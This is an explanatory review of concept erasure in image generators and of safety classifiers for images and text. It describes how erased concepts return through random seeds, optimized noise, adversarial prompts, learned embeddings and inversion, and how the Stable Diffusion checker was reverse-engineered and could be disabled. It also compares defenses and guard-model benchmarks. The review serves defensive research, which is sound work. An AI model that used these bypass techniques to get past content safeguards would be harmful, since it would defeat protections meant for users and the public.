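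Rusanovsky's team found 1,000 clearly different blocks of starting noise from which a model edited with ESD to erase garbage trucks would still redraw the same picture of one. They stopped at 1,000 and suspect there are more, so a developer could hardly solve the problem by finding and remapping each bad block. Some edits did push the concept further out in this part of the study. For Van Gogh's style, the relative distance was 6.57 with ESD, compared with 4.89 for the unedited model.

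The team also briefly tested FLUX, where the relative distances stayed below 0.8 with and without editing. They had edited FLUX with an adaptation of UCE that other researchers had already found ineffective, so the result is weak evidence of how better erasure would work on newer generators.

The study suggests that complete erasure may be intractable. That is plausible for individual pictures but less clear for concepts, because the tester starts with the target picture, and someone who already has a picture of a church gains little by making a model redraw it. The study leaves open whether a person without the picture could find such noise, or could use it to get a new picture of a church instead of a copy. That person would need either luck or a score to guide the search.

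### Drawing new seeds

Komaei Koma and colleagues measured how often erased concepts return by chance. They did no optimization. They kept each prompt unchanged and drew new starting noise, as any image program does. Their main experiment concerned nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took 200 prompts from an existing benchmark and ran each one once with the benchmark's seed, then with 20 random seeds, which made 4,000 images per method. They used an automatic detector to identify which images had failed.

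The reported figure of nearly 1,000 failures in 4,000 images covers a very wide range. The unedited model failed 3,408 times. Forget-Me-Not, a method that weakens the network's attention to a concept, failed 3,245 times, so it had hardly erased anything. ESD failed 510 times. SalUn, which edits only the weights that matter most for the concept, had the fewest failures, at 88. Its pictures also matched their prompts less well than those of any other method and had the worst image quality.

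To isolate the effect of the seed, the team kept only the prompts that had passed with the benchmark's seed. With other seeds, the concept returned in 55 percent of images for Forget-Me-Not, 25 percent for UCE, 7 percent for ESD and 1 percent for SalUn. The team call this probabilistic forgetting, since whether the concept appears depends on the seed.

A fixed seed doesn't make a model look much safer on average. ESD failed on 14 percent of prompts with the benchmark's seed and on just under 13 percent of images across the 20 random seeds, and the two rates differ by only a few percentage points for most other methods. But a fixed seed is misleading about individual prompts. A developer who sees 172 of 200 prompts pass may conclude that those 172 are safe, even though each was tested with only one seed.

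The measured failure rate also depends on how nudity is detected. For ESD, a second detector flagged about 5 percent of images, less than half the rate of the first. Human annotators found nudity in 24 percent of 2,000 images from 100 prompts. Both detectors may therefore undercount nudity, although they rank the weakest and strongest methods much as people do.

Some harmless objects came back less often. In a separate test with 500 seeds per object, a classifier recognized a church in 73.8 percent of images from the unedited model, 8.4 percent from the UCE model and 2.6 percent from the ESD model. Without special skill or software, a user who asked the UCE model for a church a dozen times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one.

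### Training on the seeds that fail

Komaei Koma and colleagues trace these failures to how erasure methods train the model. A method such as ESD draws its starting noise at random and fine-tunes the model for a limited number of steps, because more steps would damage other concepts. If only a few starting points still lead to a church, training rarely samples them and spends most of its steps on pictures without a church. The team's defense, adaptive noise sampling, keeps each method's erasure loss but changes which noise the model learns from.

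Each training step begins with a batch of $N$ random noise samples, from which the current model generates $N$ pictures. A frozen classifier, meaning one whose own weights stay fixed throughout, gives each picture a score $A_i$ between 0 and 1 for how confidently it detects the concept. The program then averages the scores over the batch,

$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i ,$$

and multiplies the ordinary erasure loss $L_i$ for each sample by its score divided by that average:

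$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i}{\hat Z + \gamma}\,L_i .$$

The small constant $\gamma$ prevents a division by almost zero once the concept has nearly disappeared and all the scores are tiny.

If a developer is erasing churches and a batch of four samples scores 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are about 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Ordinary training would have given each sample a weight of 1, so half the step would have gone to pictures that already had no churches. In practice, the team scored 20 samples at a time and updated the model on the four with the highest weights. Because the scores come from the current model, training shifts to the starting noise that still produces the concept. This approximates training on noise drawn in proportion to how strongly it brings out the concept, a technique called importance sampling.

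The team used one detector to guide training and a different one to count failures, in case the model had only learned to fool the first. They added the defense to four methods. Three of these, ACE, EAP and RECELER, are newer methods related to ESD that also fine-tune the model.

| Method | Failures in 4,000 images, before and after | Re-emergence on prompts that had passed, before and after | Training time, before and after |
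|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 → 201 | 7% → 2% | 4 h 28 min → 7 h 32 min |
| ACE | 491 → 60 | 4% → 0.5% | 4 h 40 min → 7 h 20 min |
| EAP | 1,142 → 638 | 25% → 10% | 3 h 22 min → 4 h 15 min |
| RECELER | 693 → 326 | 12% → 6% | 4 h 32 min → 7 h |

Re-emergence fell by an average of 67.2 percent across the four methods. Human annotators also found a decrease, but its size sometimes differed from what the detector measured. For ESD, they counted 480 failures in 2,000 images before and 55 after, a larger fall than the detector found. For RECELER, the count fell by only about a third, from 660 to 435.

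The extra training time comes from generating and scoring all those candidate pictures. It is modest, since the developer does this only once, on a single graphics processor, and the result is part of the weights. A standard measure of image quality improved for ESD and RECELER and worsened for ACE and EAP.

The defense needs a classifier that recognizes the concept well. When the team added noise to the classifier's input images, ESD still did better with the defense than without it, with 308 failures at the heaviest noise level. The choice of classifier mattered more for objects, where one alternative made erasure slightly worse for all four methods.

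Even with the main classifier, the method helped with objects mostly by preserving other concepts. Across ten objects, RECELER's accuracy on the concepts it was supposed to leave alone rose from 72.5 to 79.9 percent. But churches appeared more often after the team tried to erase them this way. Recognition rose from 0.4 to 4.4 percent with RECELER and from 1.8 to 5.4 percent with ACE. A developer would have to check each concept separately before relying on the method.

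The gains also shrink on newer generators. Out of 4,000 images, the number showing the erased concept fell from 1,245 to 938 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 1,002 to 703 on FLUX.1 [dev], with a different underlying erasure method on each. The unedited FLUX model showed the concept in 1,554 images, so the improved edit cut that number by a little over half but left the concept in about 18 percent of images, a high rate for an open-weight release.

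The team also tested whether the same training helps against someone who searches for prompts. It lowered the attack success rate for all four methods under both searches they tried. For ESD, the rate fell from 76 to 23 percent under one search and from 46 to 36 percent under the other. Neither search optimized the starting noise, the input this defense is meant to protect. The team describe their result as a consistent reduction in failures, not as certified removal, because extremely rare starting points may never turn up in training or testing.

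### How many seeds an evaluator needs

An evaluator can calculate in advance how likely a seed test is to miss a failure. Suppose an edited model still draws a church for 5 percent of seeds on a given prompt. Testing that prompt with one seed will miss the failure 95 percent of the time. With 20 seeds, the chance of missing it is still $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent.

One can also turn the calculation around. If $n$ independent seeds produce no failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence solves

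$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 .$$

For $n = 300$ this gives a rate of about 1 percent, since $0.99^{300}$ is roughly 0.049. The bound is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large, so an evaluator who wants to show a rate below 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 images without a failure. Even a rate of 0.1 percent may be too high for a popular model, because users who generate ten million images for the prompt would see about 10,000 failures.

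The bound applies only to what the evaluator sampled. Testing 300 seeds on "a church by a lake" doesn't establish a bound for "a village square". If the evaluator draws 300 prompts at random and uses one seed for each, the bound applies to the average failure rate over prompts of that kind, but a few prompts could still fail most of the time. Using 20 seeds for each of 15 prompts doesn't give 300 independent tests of that average, because images from the same prompt tend to fail together. Establishing the 1 percent bound separately for each of 200 prompts would require 60,000 images.

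The detector's mistakes loosen the bound further. If it catches only half of the churches, 300 images without a detection are compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent. The gap between the detectors and the human annotators in Komaei Koma and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is a realistic worry, which is a reason to have people check a sample of the images in which the detector found no church.

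These figures all come from random use and don't carry over to deliberate search. A random test estimates what share of the starting noise leads to the concept. Someone who optimizes the noise toward a score can reach very rare starting points, including some that no feasible number of random draws would find. Most of the noise that Rusanovsky's team recovered was far outside the range of typical draws. A developer who wants to know how a model holds up against search has to run a search and report the result separately from the seed test.

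## A benchmark that tests erasure beyond text prompts

Different teams tested optimized embeddings and recovered starting noise, using different concepts and measures of failure, so their results don't show which input weakens an edit most. *M-ErasureBench*, a benchmark that four researchers in Taiwan released in December 2025, allows a direct comparison. The team applied three erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gave each edited model text prompts, learned embeddings and latents recovered from pictures by inversion. ESD and UCE mostly steer the model away from a concept instead of destroying it. The third, Receler, includes training against adversarial prompts. The ten concepts were everyday objects such as airplanes, cats, ships and trucks.

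### The concept reproduction rate

The benchmark's measure is the concept reproduction rate (CRR), the percentage of generated images that still contain the erased concept:

$$\mathrm{CRR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{images in which a detector finds the concept}}{\text{images generated}} .$$

For ordinary prompts, the team generated 150 images per object, using five short phrasings with 30 seeds each, and averaged the results over the ten objects. The detector is a general-purpose model that looks for whatever object the user names. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) had already used the same detector and ten objects to test their method in *Receler*.

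Detectors make mistakes in both directions, as the seed experiments and the audit by Shi and colleagues showed. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, under three prompt searches, a face detector counted eight images as the return of an erased celebrity, though none showed a recognizable likeness. Small differences in CRR therefore mean little, but the main differences in the benchmark are large.

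### Results for the three kinds of input

With ordinary prompts, the unedited model drew the object in 96.1 percent of images. The rate was 26.5 percent for ESD, 18.5 percent for UCE and 15.0 percent for Receler. With adversarial prompts found by an existing search method, the rate rose to 66.7 percent for ESD and 36.9 percent for UCE but stayed almost the same for Receler, at 14.8 percent.

Receler's average stayed steady because increases for some objects offset decreases for others. Automobiles appeared in 51 percent of images with ordinary prompts and 79 percent with adversarial ones, while cats, deer and horses disappeared completely with the adversarial prompts. The team suggests that automobiles are hard to suppress because their appearance varies so much.

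Ordinary prompts can also get past an edit. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 descriptions of each object, some of which described, for example, a jet without using the word "airplane". The object still appeared in 40 percent of images after erasure with ESD, 42 percent with UCE and 18 percent with Receler. People often write prompts like these, so part of the weakness shows up in normal use.

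A learned embedding works like a new word. People normally fit one to pictures of something personal, such as their dog, so that a generator can draw it in new scenes. The team instead fitted embeddings to pictures of the erased objects. They obtained the latents by recovering starting noise from such pictures.

*M-ErasureBench* runs these tests at two levels of access. With full ("white-box") access, the tester prepares the embedding or latent on the edited model itself. With partial access, the tester prepares it on the original model and then passes it to the edited one. The paper calls partial access "black-box", but its poster calls it "gray-box", which fits better because the tester still needs a closely related model.

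| Input | Access | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Prompt only | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | Prompt only | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embeddings | Partial | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embeddings, reference pictures slightly altered | Partial | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Learned embeddings | Full | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Recovered latents, prompt names the object | Partial | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
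| Recovered latents, no prompt | Partial | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Recovered latents, prompt names the object | Full | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Recovered latents, no prompt | Full | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it, so the full-access results are the ones that matter for an open-weight release. The team write that full access is rarely realistic, which is true of hosted models.

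Most of the rates above 90 percent occur with full access. Learned embeddings raised the rate above 90 percent for ESD and UCE but not for Receler. Recovered latents did so for all three methods when the model sampled without a prompt. Naming the object in the prompt lowered the rate to below 60 percent for ESD and Receler, presumably because the name activates the edit, but made little difference for UCE. Huang and colleagues explain that UCE can move a concept's embedding toward that of an empty prompt, in which case naming an airplane would be much like giving no prompt.

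The highest rates are also the hardest to interpret. A recovered latent comes from a picture of the object, and without a prompt the model mostly redraws that picture. Earlier work on inversion found that even an untrained model can sometimes do this. The results for these inputs also leave out the unedited model, so there is no baseline. These results show that erasure doesn't stop a model from copying a picture it receives. The learned embeddings are better evidence that the model can still draw the concept, because sampling starts from fresh random noise and produces new images, although the embedding carries some information from the pictures used to learn it.

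### What adversarial training adds

Receler withstands adversarial prompts because of its adversarial training, which in idealized form solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; C(\theta, a),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights, $a$ for an input, and $C$ for how strongly the erased concept appears in the output. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the inputs that the developer's search covers. The search looks for the worst input in the set, and training then adjusts the weights until that input no longer works.

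Huang and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and insert a small module, which they call an eraser, after each cross-attention layer, where the prompt influences the picture. Together the erasers are only 0.37 percent of the size of the denoising network. They train the model to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

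whenever the prompt names the concept. This reverses the direction of ordinary guidance, so the word "airplane" now steers the picture away from airplanes, with a strength set by $\eta$. A penalty discourages the erasers from changing parts of the picture unrelated to the concept.

Adversarial training alternates between searching for an embedding that makes the edited model respond as the original did, with the erasers fixed, and training the erasers to block that embedding. With the erasers alone, reworded prompts brought the object back in 34.9 percent of images. Adversarial training cut this to 20.9 percent but lowered accuracy on other objects by about one point. Adding the penalty as well cut the rate to 17.6 percent and raised accuracy on other objects to 82.1 percent, the highest of any version.

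This training probably carries over to new wordings because every wording becomes an embedding that acts through the cross-attention layers. Erasers that have learned to block many embeddings related to airplanes tend to block similar ones.

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers also need to choose more carefully what the training steers the model away from. Most methods erase a concept through a single word. A model that no longer responds to "church" may still respond to "chapel" or "cathedral", and an adversarial prompt can exploit what remains. The team found a similar pattern among words for nudity, where an edit aimed at one word affected the model's response to a close synonym much more than to looser ones.

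AEGIS therefore looks for two embeddings in each round of training. One, $c^*$, is an adversarial prompt that still brings the concept back. The other, $c'$, approximates the centre of the whole family of related words. Training then minimizes

$$\left\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid c^*) - \big[\epsilon_0(z_t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_0(z_t \mid c') - \epsilon_0(z_t)\big)\big] \right\|^2 ,$$

where $z_t$ is a noisy latent, $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's prediction and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the edited model's. The model thus learns to answer the adversarial prompt by moving away from the whole family.

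To protect unrelated concepts, Li and colleagues' method removes part of any movement that would take the weights further from their original values during erasure. The share it removes starts at zero, so that erasure comes first, and can grow as training continues. The method needs no extra images of the concepts to preserve. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for ESD and 31 for the full version of AdvUnlearn, an earlier adversarial method.

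After AEGIS erased churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4, three prompt searches succeeded in 28, 6 and 8 percent of cases, compared with 70, 60 and 58 percent for ESD. Much of the improvement seems to come from the second embedding. In a test on nudity, one search succeeded in 8 percent of cases against the full method and 52 percent against a version without that embedding.

Robustness to prompts also varies a good deal between tests. When Li and colleagues tested Receler, the same three searches brought churches back in 56, 50 and 36 percent of cases. Huang and colleagues had used the first search on their ten objects and reported an average of 13.7 percent. Differences in set-up may explain some of this gap, but a developer can't assume that a good result for cats and trucks will hold for churches.

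Another advantage of AEGIS for open-weight models is that it changes the network's own weights. Li and colleagues point out that a user can easily remove a protection in a detachable module. They say this of a different method, but Receler's erasers are also separate modules attached to an unchanged network.

### Why the protection may not extend to other inputs

The searches that Li and colleagues used to test AEGIS all vary the prompt, as does the search used in its training. $\mathcal{A}$ in the formula for adversarial training therefore contains only text inputs, so the training does not push the model to suppress the concept when it arrives in another way, such as through a recovered latent, which can carry the outline of an airplane without any text.

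Receler's results fit this explanation. Its rates were 14.8 percent for adversarial prompts, 56.0 percent for embeddings learned with full access and 94.4 percent for latents without a prompt. Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in other adversarially trained methods used to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of cases where a style classifier recognized Van Gogh.

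| Method | Adversarial prompts (highest of five searches) | Learned embeddings | Inversion without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96 | 60 | 76 |
| ESD | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AdvUnlearn blocks nearly all the adversarial prompts but does worse than ESD against learned embeddings, even though ESD has no adversarial training. *BARRIER* (2026) reports similar figures for AdvUnlearn on nudity, where two prompt searches succeed at most 3.4 percent of the time and learned embeddings succeed 66.3 percent of the time. STEREO resists both kinds of input, yet inversion without a prompt still recovers the style in nearly half the cases.

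VisualErase is Xiang and colleagues' attempt to close this last gap. They start with a picture in Van Gogh's style and make a realistic version of the same scene. They then add noise to the first picture and train the model to denoise it into the second. If $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the latent of the realistic version, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture, the model should predict

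$$\epsilon_{\text{redirect}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} .$$

The team trained the model to make this prediction with both the original prompt and an empty one. When they trained with only the original prompt, inversion still recovered the style in 66 percent of cases. Adding the empty prompt reduced this to zero but damaged image quality. They repaired most of the damage by also training the model to treat the realistic pictures as the original model did.

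Resistance to inversion also depends on which weights the training changes. When the team updated only the parts of the cross-attention layers that read the prompt, inversion succeeded in 46 percent of cases, even with the empty prompt included in training. It never succeeded when the team updated all the attention layers.

These results are encouraging, but VisualErase has an advantage on the inversion test. It trains on noisy pictures of the concept, which resemble the inputs that inversion supplies, and the same team developed the test. The Van Gogh comparison also used only 50 cases per test. The results are good evidence that a developer can extend protection to a known kind of input, but weaker evidence about inputs that nobody has tried yet.

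### A repair during sampling

The benchmark's developers propose a defense of their own, IRECE, which works during sampling and requires no retraining. Partway through, the program reads the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the unfinished picture responds to a word such as "airplane". It adds up the maps from all layers and marks the regions where the total exceeds a threshold. In the resulting mask $M$, marked positions have the value 1 and all others 0. The program then replaces the marked part of the latent $x_t$ with fresh random noise $\xi$,

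$$x_t^* = (1 - M) \odot x_t + M \odot \xi ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The edited model resumes sampling from there. With the outline of the airplane gone, it fills the gap with something that suits the rest of the picture. In the team's examples, airplanes and ships mostly vanish, while cats and automobiles tend to give way to other content.

If the program intervenes too early, it disrupts the structure of the whole picture, and if it intervenes too late, too few steps remain to blend in the new content. A low threshold can also remove things near the object, while a high one can leave traces of it.

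The team reports in its summary that IRECE reduces CRR by up to 40 percent, but its detailed results include reductions of about 40 to 58 percentage points. For latents tested with full access and no prompt, the rate fell from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler and from 94.9 to 54.4 for UCE. These rates are still well above what the same models produce with ordinary prompts, and automobiles still appeared in 63 to 82 percent of images. IRECE helped less in some other conditions. For example, when the prompt named the object, ESD's rate fell by only about 12 points, to 44 percent.

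The main objection to IRECE for open-weight models is that a user can leave it out, as with any protection outside the weights. The version in the main text also takes its attention maps from the original model, and a developer could hardly publish that model alongside the edited one. The team's algorithm for full access uses the edited model's own maps instead.

IRECE is better suited to a hosted image editor. If such a service uses inversion to edit uploaded pictures, a customer can supply a latent that contains an erased concept without having the weights. The provider controls the sampling program, so it can make sure IRECE runs every time.

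## Safety classifiers that judge prompts and outputs

An output filter checks the finished image, so unlike concept erasure, it works the same way whether the image came from a prompt, a learned embedding or a recovered latent. But it protects only as well as its classifier recognizes unwanted content. Stability AI's 2022 release of Stable Diffusion included such a filter, and outside researchers soon reverse-engineered it.

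### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The checker relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into embeddings, placing a picture of a church close to the words "a church". When the generator finished a picture, the program computed its embedding $u$ and compared it with 17 stored embeddings $c_i$, each standing for a sensitive concept. It rejected the picture if the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, was too high for any of them:

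$$\frac{u \cdot c_i}{\|u\|\,\|c_i\|} > \tau_i .$$

Each concept had its own threshold $\tau_i$. If an image resembled one of three further "special care" concepts, the checker became stricter by lowering the thresholds for the other 17. The user saw a black image in place of a rejected one.

The developers documented none of this. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the public code. The code gave the concepts only as lists of numbers, but the team identified 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts were depictions of children. The checker therefore did not screen for violence or gore, and it also missed some sexual images.

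The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When the team asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 attempts. It rejected none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden or "a man". CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, which nobody could have guessed from a general description of the checker.

The people responsible for the checker told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the list to spare users the explicit terms. The researchers thought this was a fair reason but that the secrecy did more harm, because a company building an application on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell that it needed a second filter for violence. They recommended that developers publish what a filter covers and how it is known to fail. They also thought removing sensitive material from the training data would probably prevent more misuse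 than any output filter.

Users could also simply disable the checker, since it ran on their own computers as a separate step after the generator.

### How well image classifiers do now

Newer classifiers cover more kinds of content, though unevenly. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images from the web and AI generators, in 11 categories ranging from sexual content to spam. Five were conventional classifiers, including the Stable Diffusion checker, and three used general-purpose models that can answer questions about a picture. GPT-4V, one of those three, did best.

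The team reported F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, and recall, $R$, is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags. The score

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

is high only if both are high. It averaged nearly 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but less than 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Some of the apparent error reflects disagreement about what counts as unsafe. The three team members who labelled the images reached an agreement of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

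Several classifiers trained only on real-world images did worse on AI-generated ones, which often look like paintings or arrange several pictures in a grid. This weakness matters for a filter attached to an image generator, because every picture it checks is AI-generated.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, studied how much the harmless parts of a scene affect a classifier's verdict. They generated 36,000 unsafe images with varied surroundings. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual images, depending on the classifier. The team built the collection to study this weakness, so the rates don't estimate how many images a classifier would miss in everyday use. The nearly ninefold difference between classifiers is more useful to a developer, who could easily pick a poor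 one after testing only simple scenes.

### Text guard models and prompts they have not seen

For language models, the usual safety classifier is a guard model, a smaller language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (November 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections. Young created the other 145 for the study, and many of these put a harmful request into a plausible professional setting. The table gives the results for seven of the models, in percent.

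| Guard model | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 57.6 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9 | 65.7 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2 | 95.9 | 57.5 | 29.7 |
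| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall result but also the largest drop, from 91.0 percent on public prompts to 33.8 percent on new ones. One possible cause is test-set contamination, meaning that the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A model can then label those prompts from memory, so its score is a poor measure of how well it handles new ones. Public benchmarks are prone to this because researchers publish them on the web, where developers collect training data.

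Young doesn't claim to have proved contamination. The new prompts also differ in style from the public ones, and a guard model that had mostly learned to spot openly harmful wording would do badly on them even if it had never seen the benchmark.

The mix of prompts also exaggerates some of the drops. The public prompts included 500 harmless ones, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, so a lenient model scores better on the public set by letting nearly everything through. Working back from the published percentages corrects for this. LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked about 22 percent of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 percent of the harmful new ones, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix. Qwen3Guard-8B blocked about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and at most 36 percent of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real.

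With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, and Young acknowledges that the prompts may favor attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Neither problem could explain a drop of more than 50 points. A company choosing a guard model should still test it on its own unpublished prompts, since Young's will eventually end up in training data too.

The test also counted an answer as an error if it contained no clear verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B explicitly allowed 12.5 percent of the harmful prompts, blocked 49.9 percent, and gave no clear verdict on the rest, more than a third. In 11.1 percent of its responses, it replied to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. The surrounding software has to handle such cases, and the safe choice is to block anything that doesn't receive a clear "safe" verdict.

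### Missed content and wrongly blocked content

LlamaGuard-3-8B allowed 97.3 percent of harmless prompts but blocked only 21.8 percent of harmful ones. Judging a filter requires both figures, because a filter that never blocked anything would allow every harmless prompt.

Most classifiers produce a score, and whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold above which the software blocks. A lower threshold misses less harmful content and blocks more harmless content. If the score is a well-calibrated probability $p$ that the content is harmful, and a miss costs $C_m$ while a wrongful block costs $C_b$, blocking is the better choice when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_b$, or

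$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m} .$$

Someone who thinks missing harmful content is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking harmless content should block everything with a score above 0.1. A children's drawing app and a medical charity would reasonably choose different thresholds for nudity. In the documentation for its general moderation service, OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, and warns that they may have to recalibrate when the company updates the underlying model.

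Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier or a person who reviews the uncertain cases.

### Whether to publish a classifier

Much of this evidence exists because developers published their classifiers. Rando and colleagues could find the gaps in the Stable Diffusion checker because its code and concept embeddings were public. Young left out commercial moderation services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Publishing a classifier also lets a small company run it without sending its customers' messages or pictures to another firm.

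Publishing a safety classifier exposes its scores and, if it is differentiable, its gradients. Anyone with the file can check how close an input comes to the threshold, repeatedly and undetected. They can then use the scores to guide a search, which is also why classifier guidance is a useful probe of erased models. In Qu and colleagues' tests, classifiers built on general-purpose models were more resilient than conventional ones but remained vulnerable to a tester with full access.

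A company that keeps the classifier on its own servers can monitor and limit queries, but customers have to trust its account of how well the classifier works unless the company lets outsiders test it.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, which labels content according to a written policy, but chose not to publish those of its classifier for child sexual abuse material. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard has F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 percent on two moderation benchmarks, against 82.8 and 81.3 percent for an internal model, so outsiders get nearly the same performance on these tests. The company cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run.

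### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

Companies have traditionally looked for CSAM by hash matching, which compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. New material, including AI-generated material, has no such fingerprint, so companies need a classifier to find it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have depended on fewer than a handful of these classifiers, and that the makers disclosed very little about them.

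On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model and where the model fails. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing flagged content.

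Organizations apply for access and, once approved, send images to OpenAI's servers free of charge. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that receives such reports. NCMEC also helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so outside researchers can't assemble their own test set, and publishing the weights would help them less than publishing those of other classifiers.

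OpenAI evaluated the classifier on a held-out set of images, on pictures that users had uploaded to its products, and with partner companies. On the uploads, it estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct, and reviewers would have to look at roughly half as many harmless images, or fewer, for each abusive one.

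Each partner company measured something different, so their results aren't comparable. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations.

The model card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in real use. If a share $\pi$ of all images contains the unwanted content, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of those images and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

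$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

A hypothetical classifier finds 90 percent of pictures that show churches and wrongly flags one in every thousand that don't. On a test set in which half the pictures show churches, 99.9 percent of its flags are correct. On a website where one picture in 10,000 shows a church, it correctly flags an average of 0.9 pictures and raises about ten false alarms for every 10,000 pictures, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. An organization that uses the test-set figure to decide how many reviewers it needs will hire far too few.

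The most serious limitation OpenAI discloses is that its classifier detects CSAM less reliably when the child is Black. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. The classifier was thus two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image of a Black child. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that images of abuse involving Black children could go undetected more often if the test set is representative. Other suppliers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better. OpenAI's classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and the company has not yet tested it on video.

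ROOST praises the disclosure, as do Rodriguez and colleagues, though neither is entirely detached. Coop supported the classifier from its launch, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST. Their argument still holds, because a platform that knows about these gaps can lower its threshold or send more images to human reviewers. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

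### Remedies and where they work

Developers can train a classifier on the kinds of input that defeat it. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) describes a filter that checks the prompt and the image together. Its training data include prompts and images with small changes, each kept within a fixed limit. As with adversarially trained erasure, this training may not protect against changes of another kind or size.

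More suitable training data can help even without such alterations. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on their labelled images, many of them AI-generated. The fine-tuned model had the best results of the classifiers they compared on five outside datasets, and it withstood adversarial changes to images much better.

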